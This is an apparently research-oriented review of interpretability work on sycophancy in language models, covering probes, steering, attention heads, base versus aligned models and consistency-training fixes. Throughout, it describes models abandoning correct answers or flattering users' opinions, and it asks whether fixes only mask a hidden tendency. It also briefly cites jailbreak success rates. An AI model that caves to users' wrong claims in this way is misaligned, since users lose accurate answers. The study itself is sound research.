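An honest model needs to represent both that the claim is false and that the user believes it, so that it can tell the user the capital is Canberra and explain the mistake. Finding these representations after a fix therefore doesn't show that the fix failed. Only a signal that the model is about to agree comes close to the tendency to agree, and even that signal may reflect the decision rather than cause it. Just before a model writes "yes" or "no", its final activation has to favour one of them, so a probe there should predict the answer whether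 or not the model has a hidden tendency.

The layer and the token also affect what a probe detects. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the direction for agreeing with users who are wrong to the direction for agreeing with users who are right. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. An early-layer probe for sycophancy may therefore detect agreement of any kind, including agreement with users who are right.

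If researchers take the activation after the model has replied, the probe can use the wording of the reply. Genadi and colleagues trained their probes on examples that included the model's second answer, and when the model caved, that answer often contained phrases such as "My apologies". But a model can also apologize without caving. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma on the T-Rex question, its reply included "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and then repeated its original, correct answer. A probe that had learned to detect apologies would have classified this reply as sycophantic.

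The choice of labels probably also explains much of an apparent conflict between two studies. Pandey found that attention heads write sycophancy and factual falsehood in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 depending on the model. Genadi and colleagues found an average similarity of −0.22 between their sycophancy direction and one for truthfulness. Pandey's sycophancy direction separates prompts with wrong claims from prompts with right ones, so it should resemble a direction for falsehood. Genadi and colleagues' direction separates conversations in which the model gives in from those in which it holds firm. Steering along their truthfulness direction made the model more accurate but did little to stop it from changing correct answers.

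### What survived in Pandey's experiment

Pandey's DPO experiment, in which sycophancy fell sharply while a probe's score barely moved, is among the best evidence for masking. However, Pandey labelled the probe's training examples by whether the user's claim was wrong, not by how the model replied. The signal that survived DPO therefore indicated that the claim was false, and a good fix should preserve that signal.

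Pandey's interventions support this interpretation, since silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree with more false claims. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement with false claims from 10.5% to 100%. Under this interpretation, the larger effect of this removal in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1 could mean that the newer model relies more on its ability to detect the user's error.

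The role of the heads varies, though. Pandey silenced them in six models and measured the change in the logit for agreeing minus the logit for disagreeing, then compared this with the effect of silencing other heads with equally large output weights.

| Model | Shared heads silenced | Comparison heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
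| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In five of the six models, silencing the shared heads pushed the model towards agreement. In Qwen3-8B it did the opposite, so the heads there may contribute to deference. DPO reduced sycophancy most in the Mistral family, but silencing the shared heads in Mistral-7B had only slightly more effect than silencing the comparison heads, so it is hard to tell what the surviving signal does there.

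Defenders of the masking view can reasonably reply that if a model agrees with most false claims once it loses the signal that they are false, something else must be pushing it to agree. The signal counteracts this tendency, which Pandey's probe did not measure. The shared heads can also contribute to agreement themselves. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads was enough to return sycophancy to its normal level of 32% or higher, and restoring a single head in Phi-4 raised it from 1% to 41%.

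The experiment with restored heads is weak support, because a model with nearly all its attention switched off is far from its normal state, and the same procedure never produced agreement in Mistral. The argument about a hidden pull towards agreement is stronger. With its shared heads silenced, Gemma-2-2B agreed with most of users' false claims, though it still judged isolated statements as accurately as before. It evidently kept some ability to recognize falsehoods but failed to use it when a user was involved. This counts against the alternative explanation that the model detected no error and agreed by default, which would be sensible because users are often right. A pull towards agreement therefore probably exists in Gemma, but the probe's steady score is not evidence of whether DPO weakened it.

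### When an old probe stops working

A probe that fails after a fix can also mislead, because training can rotate a direction so that the model carries the same information along a different line. Suppose the old probe scores an activation by its first number. After the fix, two prompts on which the model caves have activations (1, 5) and (4, 6), and two on which it holds firm have (2, 1) and (3, 2). On the first number, the caving prompt scores higher in two of the four caving-firm pairs, so the old probe's AUROC is 0.5. On the second number, it scores higher in all four, so a probe trained on the new activations would have an AUROC of 1.

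If the direction rotates by more than 90 degrees, the old probe can rank the examples backwards. Reversing the sign of its direction then reverses every comparison. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC(−w) = 1 − AUROC(w).

An AUROC of 0.2 is therefore as informative as one of 0.8, and only a value near 0.5 means that the old direction has become useless. In small samples the AUROC can fall below 0.5 by chance, so researchers should choose the direction's sign on one set of prompts and test it on another.

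A small, informal series of blog posts by one person in 2026 illustrates both rotation and how fragile such measurements are. In *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the author trained Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering answers, which raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467, and then tried to undo this with 3,074 preference pairs. The author also trained a probe on the sycophantic model to predict, from the last token of a prompt, whether the model was about to give a sycophantic answer. The author then applied this probe unchanged to each repaired model and averaged its AUROC over all 36 layers.

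The series compares DPO with two relatives. SimPO drops the reference copy and rewards the average log-probability per token. IPO keeps the reference copy but changes the loss to

loss = (ρ − 1/(2β))²,

where ρ is the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss. DPO's pressure to change fades as ρ grows, whereas IPO pushes ρ towards a fixed target, which is 5 when β = 0.1.

| Method | Sycophancy score | Old probe, early posts | Old probe, later rerun |
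|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.268 | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 0.503, then 0.429 | 0.676 |
| IPO | 0.281 | 0.365 | 0.538 |

In the early posts, SimPO looked like a clear case of rotation. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* reports that the old probe scored at chance and that the old and new probe directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.082). A new probe could predict sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.731, even after the author had removed the main direction. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* reports that after IPO, the old probe scored 0.365 and a new one 0.811. If its predictions were reversed, the old probe would have scored 0.635, nearly as high as its 0.677 on the DPO model. The author's significance test looked at the highest score across layers, so it could not have detected a reliable reversal.

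The rerun in *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* undermines these results. The old probe now scored above 0.5 on all three models, so the reversal had disappeared. The posts also disagree about the structure of the signal after IPO. In the earlier post, removing the main direction did not reduce a new probe's performance, but in the later one it cut the probe's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.372. A reversed direction could explain a low score from an old probe but not from a newly trained one, so a score that far below chance suggests a problem with the measurement. The series is therefore much more useful as an illustration of how rotation would look than as evidence about what SimPO and IPO do.

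A later post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, compares models by the AUROC of a new probe at its best layer. The least sycophantic model was trained with DPO on answers that a larger model had revised to follow written principles. Its sycophancy score was 0.166, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.853 in the deliberately sycophantic model. With only 500 prompts, that difference is too small to show that the fix made sycophancy easier to decode. Still, judging the fixes by decodability would have ranked this model last. The author notes that the experiments don't show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

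### Controls for steering

Steering avoids the main weakness of probes because it changes what the model does. But a strong enough push can produce behaviour that a model would never show on its own. Tripathy and Buckmann, for example, used a push 40 times the normal difference between names.

Suppose steering a fixed model along a chosen direction makes it cave on 60% of questions instead of 2%. If a random direction of the same length raises caving to 55%, steering has mostly just disrupted the model. If the random direction has little effect, the chosen direction does influence caving. To test whether the fix left something behind, researchers also need to steer a model that never had the tendency. If that model caves on 58% of questions under the same steering, the direction has this effect on models generally, and the 60% result is almost no evidence that the fix left anything behind.

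Genadi and colleagues steered each model's attention heads against sycophancy, and they included random directions in the experiment. They learned the sycophancy directions on TruthfulQA, then tried them on two other question sets, MMLU and ARC. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that each model abandoned when steered against sycophancy.

| Model and questions | No steering | Random direction | Learned direction |
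|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40.7 | 45.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMLU | 52.0 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC | 52.4 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 63.9 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

The learned direction did better than the random one every time, so some of its effect is specific to that direction. But in Llama on TruthfulQA, the random direction accounts for 9 of the 26.7 points by which steering reduced caving. On MMLU, the learned direction beat the random one by only 3.1 points, and instructing Llama to stay truthful worked slightly better than steering (58.3%).

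Genadi and colleagues steered heads that attend most to the user's disagreement and the model's own apologetic phrases. Steering them may therefore work by weakening the influence of the user's doubt, which an honest model should still be able to detect.

Vennemeyer and colleagues give a clear example of steering that creates a behaviour. Because they kept only questions the model could answer, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a false claim on their arithmetic problems before steering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while genuine agreement and praise changed by about 1 point at most. Steering along the directions for genuine agreement and praise hardly affected sycophantic agreement. So if the same steering produced sycophancy in a model that had been given a data-level fix, that alone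 would not show that the fix had hidden it.

They also tested less artificial prompts. On questions from TruthfulQA with a user's misconception added, the unsteered model agreed with the misinformation 49.8% of the time, and steering was less selective. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier.

A steering result for one kind of sycophancy may not apply to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, where a model stops correcting a false claim, with opinion sycophancy, where it gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view. For each kind, the study collected 1,000 conversations from each of two models, half of them sycophantic, and recorded the activations at the end of the model's reply.

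In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.98 on new factual examples and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11), where steering one kind with the other's direction was much less effective. A developer who fixed factual sycophancy in Llama and checked the result with a factual probe could miss most of what the model represents about deference to opinions. Baez and colleagues tried to balance the length, topic and wording of the conversations but acknowledge that other differences between the two groups probably remained.

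These three studies show that directions can influence sycophancy in ordinary chat models. That is a starting point for the causal test, but none of the studies steered a model before and after a data-level fix.

### Looking for caving before it happens

A probe for the tendency itself should predict, before the model replies, whether it will cave. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for this signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered trivia questions and then faced one of four kinds of pushback, such as bare doubt or an emotional appeal. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. The researchers computed a difference of means from the residual stream at the last token before the second answer.

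Some questions make caving more likely, so the researchers compared conversations in which the model caved with conversations about the same question in which it held firm. They averaged the differences in the model's internal representations across questions to get a direction, then tested it on questions they had left out. They also shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the procedure. Before running the test, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score clearly above the shuffled results.

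| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the examples that produced the direction | 0.81 in a pilot, 0.62 with more data | 0.71 |
| Tested on new questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control: does the prompt contain pushback? | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The apparent signal came mostly from overfitting. The pilot had 52 conversations and 1,536 numbers in each activation, so a difference of means could separate almost any two groups. When the probe predicted whether the model would give in on new questions, its score was barely above the shuffled threshold for Qwen and below it for Llama. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back, although much of that result may reflect the length and format of the prompt.

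Small models may still have an internal tendency to cave. Aamir and Bin Adil tested only one kind of direction at one token and did not examine individual attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues had their best results. They also planned to remove the direction and watch for a change in behaviour, but only if it passed the decoding test. It failed, so they never ran that experiment. The overfitting is the more important finding for studies of fixes, because anyone who had accepted the pilot's score of 0.81 and tracked that direction through a fix would have been measuring changes in noise.

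## Whether the tendency was there before alignment training

The masking view assumes that a fix hides an older tendency without removing it. Gender stereotypes fit this assumption because models learn them in pretraining. Sycophancy may instead come from assistant training, since a base model only continues text and has no user to please. In that case, a later fix could still mask sycophancy, but the comparison with stereotypes would be weaker. Developers could also prevent sycophancy more simply by changing the assistant data.

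### Base models in chat format

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared base and instruct models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. The study used seven types of cue, including a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, solved examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen a wrong option.

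| Family | Cases of caving, base | Cases of caving, instruct | Base as a share of instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% |

Qwen is a clear exception. Its developers used earlier Qwen instruct models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it, so the base model may have learned assistant-like behavior. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

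A base model might represent the pull of a cue without acting on it. Building a probe for that pull requires examples of caving, and 11 cases are too few, so the researchers used the instruct model's labels. They ran the prompts on which the instruct model had caved or held firm through the base model and computed a difference-of-means direction from the base model's activations. They tested each direction on a held-out dataset.

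Instruct models may simply cave more on hard questions, and a probe could detect the difficulty. To control for this, the researchers ran the same probe on the prompts without cues and subtracted its score:

cue gap = AUROC with the cue − AUROC without the cue.

In the four families other than Qwen, the base models' average gap was between 0.01 and 0.09. In the instruct models, the directions beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues concluded that alignment training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the instruct figure is measured against chance and so still includes any effect of question difficulty. The base models' gap also varied widely by cue. It was 0.17 for a suggested answer, the cue closest to ordinary sycophancy, and averaged 0.03 for five other cues.

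The researchers also followed OLMo-2 through its training stages. Its caving rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations and comes before DPO. After fine-tuning, the directions already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model. On this evidence, assistant training produces most of the susceptibility.

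### The same question in plain text

In October, three of the same researchers found that the prompt format distorts this comparison (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026, *Many Biases, One Circuit*). The July study gave the base and instruct models identical prompts in chat format, which marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Base models handle that format badly. Without a cue, four of the six base models in the October study answered only 11 to 16% of questions correctly in it, so they had few correct answers to abandon when a cue was added.

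The Llama base model in the July study had low accuracy, and it also caved on just 11 of the 3,173 correctly answered questions where it either caved or held firm. A model that always chose option A would look equally robust, because it would sometimes be right and would never switch. Holding firm in chat format may therefore show only that the base model hardly responds to the prompt.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin repeated the comparison in plain text, which both kinds of model can read. They counted only questions that both the base and aligned models answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the percentage of those questions on which each model gave in to the cue.

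| Family | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned | Chat format, base | Chat format, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, alignment seems to create caving in four of the six models. In plain text, the base models cave often, and alignment significantly lowers the rate in four models. It raises the rate only in OLMo-2, and that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, with base models caving to an asserted wrong answer at least as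 often as instruct models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### Reader and writer heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin then looked for the attention heads responsible. They patched each head by replacing its output at the last token, where the answer begins, with its output on the uncued question, and counted how often the model returned to the correct answer. Patching the best eight heads together reversed 69% of caving in Gemma-2-9B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, across four types of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads, and patching the best eight reversed only 44%.

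The text of the four cues differs greatly, but their effects depend largely on the same heads. When the researchers left out one type of cue while choosing heads, the heads they chose still reversed 60 to 98% of the caving that cue caused in the two models they tested.

The researchers call a head a reader if it usually attends most strongly from the last token to the letter of the cued option. A writer is a head that usually attends elsewhere, but patching it reverses a lot of caving. The names suggest that readers find the letter and writers carry it into the answer. The evidence for that path is thin, since they tested it only in Gemma-2-2B, where the writers also passed on the effects of randomly chosen heads. A reader may also attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it.

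To test whether alignment training had made these heads follow cues, the researchers copied weights from base models into aligned ones. A head's query weights determine what it attends to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If alignment training had created this tendency, restoring the base model's weights should reduce caving.

Putting the base model's weights back into the readers and writers made almost no difference to how often the models caved. The main test used Tulu 3, an openly documented training pipeline that starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the Tulu model caved on 80% of the test items. With the base model's weights in three readers and three writers, it caved on 81 to 82%. In Gemma-2-2B, caving fell from 100% to between 95 and 99%.

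Copying the first twelve layers of the fine-tuned model into the Llama base model raised the base model's rate of caving in chat format from 21% to 90%. This suggests that assistant training matters mainly by changing what earlier layers pass to these heads. But the copied layers also raised the base model's accuracy without cues from 3% to 72%, so much of the increase in caving may come from the model becoming able to answer in chat format.

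### How little training brings out caving

Gupta, Zhang and Jin next trained the Llama base model with LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They then tested it in chat format on 400 items on which Llama's instruct model had given the cued wrong answer. The newly trained model also gave that answer on 86 to 94% of them, depending on which examples were used in training. The Tulu model, whose supervised fine-tuning used 939,000 examples, did so on 80%.

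The new caving depended largely on the eight attention heads already found in Llama's instruct model. Patching them reversed 54 to 73% of it, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Training on 200 examples of code also raised the caving rate to between 81 and 91%, though a smaller share of that caving depended on those heads, so the training evidently did not need to contain anything like sycophancy. However, the briefly trained models answered only about half the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the full Tulu model.

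Some of the effect appears in the base model without further training. When the researchers placed eight generic dialogue turns before each question, the base model caved in chat format 69% of the time, up from 22%. They then gave it the same eight texts without the user and assistant markers. On 41 items it answered correctly with both prefixes, it caved on 46% after the marked turns and on none after the unmarked text. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the items came from only 11 questions.

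The simplest reading is that learning the chat format lets a base model respond to a chat prompt and its cues much as it already responds to those in plain text. If so, developers could search their assistant data for sycophantic examples and find little worth removing. Fel and colleagues tried to fix OLMo 3 by filtering its preference pairs and failed, which is consistent with this reading, although those pairs came from a later stage of training.

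### What reinforcement learning adds

Later training stages change how strongly a model responds to a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin measure this with susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it names. After DPO, the Tulu 3 and OLMo-2 pipelines finish with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Susceptibility rose during this final stage in 12 of 13 tests, significantly in 11. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it rose by about 7 percentage points for suggested answers phrased with different degrees of confidence.

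To find where the increase came from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on every earlier token. They ran the DPO checkpoint with the patterns that the reinforcement-learning checkpoint produced on the same prompt, in six layers just below the first reader, and left everything else alone. Then they did the reverse. The fraction of the difference that a swap moves is

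M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own),

where S is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. Suppose a cue raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in the DPO checkpoint and by 0.38 in the other. If the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.35 with the borrowed patterns, then M = 0.05/0.08, or about 63%.

The real swaps moved 72 and 73% of the difference in Tulu 3, and 61 and 62% in OLMo-2. The first controls failed a rule the researchers had set in advance, because swapping two random sets of Tulu layers, both of which included the layer with the main writer head, moved almost as much. In a second round that excluded the layers with readers and writers, all 20 random sets for each model moved less than 30%. The reinforcement-learning stage therefore seems to act largely by redirecting attention in and around an existing circuit. The estimates come from fewer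 than 60 items per model.

The effect also depends on the training recipe. Meta's instruct model starts from the same Llama base as Tulu 3 but is 15 to 16 percentage points less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint.

### Where an opinion meets the answer

Two studies trace what happens inside a model between the user's opinion and the wrong answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (*When Truth Is Overridden*, 2025) gave seven models MMLU questions together with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. The seven included Pythia, OPT and Falcon models that had received only pretraining, which again suggests that the tendency doesn't require assistant training. But the rate includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so in a weak model it partly measures copying the user's answer rather than abandoning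 a correct one.

Wang, Li and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show what answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had an advantage in the first ten layers. The two separated between layers 16 and 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The researchers describe this as late layers overriding the model's knowledge. Their curves suggest a slightly different account, because the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt included the user's opinion.

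They also patched activations in both directions. Activations from the plain prompt reduced sycophancy, and activations from the prompt with an opinion induced it. But in Llama they patched layer 32, the last one, so the experiment shows little about where the effect starts.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found an earlier step that the logit lens misses. They compared a plain question with two altered versions. One added a wrong opinion. The other added no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason, for example from D to B. Components that matter in both versions probably help the model retrieve any answer, while those that matter only in the version with the opinion probably carry the opinion.

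In Llama, the components that retrieve an answer started at layer 17, but the opinion was already influencing the last token from around layer 12, through a small set of attention heads. On questions selected because the model answered sycophantically, patching four of these heads cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The late layers therefore still retrieve an answer as usual, but an earlier signal leads them to retrieve the wrong one.

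Chen, Ying and colleagues then ran the experiment on the Llama base model. The base and instruct models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both models (0.117 and 0.118, on a scale where 1 means that patching one head fully restores the original answer). The instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Post-training therefore roughly doubled the strength of the opinion signal and left the effect of the retrieval heads almost unchanged. The prompts in this comparison stated "The answer is (B)" without "I believe", so they tested how the models treat an assertion rather than a user's view.

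### Old heads, newer triggers

The July and October results are compatible if the heads exist before alignment training and later training shapes when they respond. The July probe looked for a direction in the base model's activations on chat-format prompts. If the heads are mostly inactive in that format, the probe will find little because their output can't distinguish one prompt from another. Once supervised fine-tuning makes them respond to chat prompts, the direction should appear, as it did in OLMo-2. The labels borrowed from the instruct version could also hide a signal, because the base model may cave on different questions. Repeating the probe in plain text, with labels based on when the base model itself caves, would test this explanation.

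The masking view is therefore right that there is something older beneath a fix. Pandey also checked a base model and found that it already had the heads shared by sycophancy and lying. But these heads respond to a mislabelled example or an irrelevant fact as well as to a user's opinion, and they help the model use correct information, so they don't look much like a stereotype. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to the cue to a tenth, the model lost 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. A developer could remove a gender stereotype from a hiring tool without losing much performance, but a model without these heads would probably be worse at taking a correct hint. A good fix could reasonably leave the heads in place and change when they act, so they are also a natural place to look for its effects.

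*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the July result more directly. The researchers looked for character traits, including sycophancy, at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't follow a system prompt, so they described a fictional character with the trait and had the model continue the story. From these stories they computed a direction for each trait, called a persona vector. Usable directions appeared within about the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished instruct model still made it express the traits more strongly.

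These directions represent something different from the July ones. A model trained on a lot of fiction can portray a flatterer without flattering anyone, whereas Gupta and colleagues looked for a sign that a model would give up a particular answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the sycophancy direction had a weaker effect after DPO, which they interpret as suppression. But they measured the effect relative to each model's own unsteered level. Fel and colleagues found that OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO, so the smaller increase may partly reflect a higher starting point.

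### Beyond multiple choice

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can copy the letter named in a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tried open trivia questions, where patching their circuit reversed only 15.6% of caving in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama, compared with 7.1% and 5.4% for the best random sets. Chen, Ying and colleagues had more success with the opinion heads. Eight of the ten strongest were the same on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, as on multiple choice. This overlap shows that largely the same heads matter most in both settings, but not that they account for as much of the caving on open questions.

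Bare doubt, like the "are you sure?" in the T-Rex example, works partly through different heads than a stated answer does. In Llama, only four of the ten strongest heads were the same for both. Several of the heads specific to doubt encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. Their comparison of base and instruct models did not include bare doubt, so it is unclear whether those heads predate assistant training.

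The broadest evidence from free-form answers is behavioural. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. One measures how often a model drops a correct answer when a user argues against it. Another measures agreement with a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how much replies to requests for advice show habits such as emotional validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

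| Benchmark | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Sycophancy in advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Whether sycophancy predates alignment therefore depends on the kind of sycophancy. Base models drop correct answers more often than any of the later checkpoints in the table, which agrees with the plain-text results. Agreement with opinions is already well above neutral in base models and grows with training. Sycophancy in advice rises sharply when a model learns to act as an assistant, so this kind best fits the idea that assistant training creates the tendency. Preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage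 points.

These averages don't show some changes within stages. SmolLM3 had an extra stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, after which it abandoned only 24.5% of its correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning brought the rate back up to 53.4%. Base models also wrote more malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from stronger chat models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears at this stage may have come from those models' preference training.

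## Whether the old mechanism is still in use after consistency training

The attention heads that carry a cue to the answer exist before assistant training, so a fix for sycophancy could disable them, change what reaches them, or leave them alone and correct their effect in later layers. Comparing versions of consistency training is the most direct way to find out which happens, because one version trains on a model's outputs and others on its internal activity. In October 2026, researchers compared four versions on the same data and then examined the heads.

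### Matching outputs or activations

Every version but one uses pairs of prompts. In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?", with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. The wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" at the start.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is a data-level fix. The model first answers the clean prompt. Developers then attach that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt and train the model to produce it:

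BCT loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. If the model answers B to the clean prompt but gives B a probability of only 0.2 on the wrapped one, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. Any internal change that raises the probability will do.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, sets a target for the internal activations instead:

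ACT loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖².

h is the model's activation on the wrapped prompt, and h₀ is the activation of a frozen copy of the starting model on the clean prompt. If the clean activation is (4, 3) and the wrapped one is (6, 2), that token and layer contribute 2² + 1² = 5. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, leaving out the cue and everything before it. Training on every token position made the model behave erratically. ACT needs no answers, but both methods assume that the model already behaves well on clean prompts.

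The idea for ACT came from the patching test described earlier, in which Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time. A model with zero ACT loss on every token would behave much like the patched one. ACT training raised the rate only from 49% to 64%, about two-fifths of the gain from patching.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalizes differences between where each attention head attends on the clean prompt and on the wrapped prompt. A similar method matches activity inside the MLP layers.

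### Signs that the methods learn different solutions

BCT and ACT give similar results on sycophancy. The table shows how often each model in Irpan and colleagues' study avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
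| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

To test whether the two methods were the same, the researchers tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT moved the activations on wrapped prompts further from those on clean prompts, and ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. They concluded that the methods produce mechanistically different solutions. The methods also differed on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one set of harmful requests, BCT cut the jailbreak success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%.

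The loss curves show that BCT doesn't restore the clean activations, but not which components the answer depends on. A model's activations can change a great deal while the same few heads still determine whether it answers A or B.

Gautam and colleagues looked more closely at the activations of Gemma 3 4B on 300 sycophancy prompts. For each method, they averaged the shift that training caused at the last token of the prompt:

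Δ = mean(h after training − h before training).

At layer 13, the directions for ACT, AttCT and the MLP method were similar, with average cosine similarities of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's direction was nearly perpendicular to all three. By layer 28, it pointed partly opposite to them in the MLP output, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.45. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions did not produce the shared direction.

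They also tested whether these directions act through the residual stream by adding each one at an earlier point, then subtracting the resulting shift in the residual stream at a later layer. The subtraction removed almost all of the effect for all four methods, so they describe BCT as writing a different correction into the same pathway. This result is not very informative, though, because later layers receive nearly everything through the residual stream. They got a more informative result by pasting a single layer-26 activation from the ACT model into the original model, which recovered 78% of the accuracy that training had gained on questions where the original model had followed the wrong suggestion.

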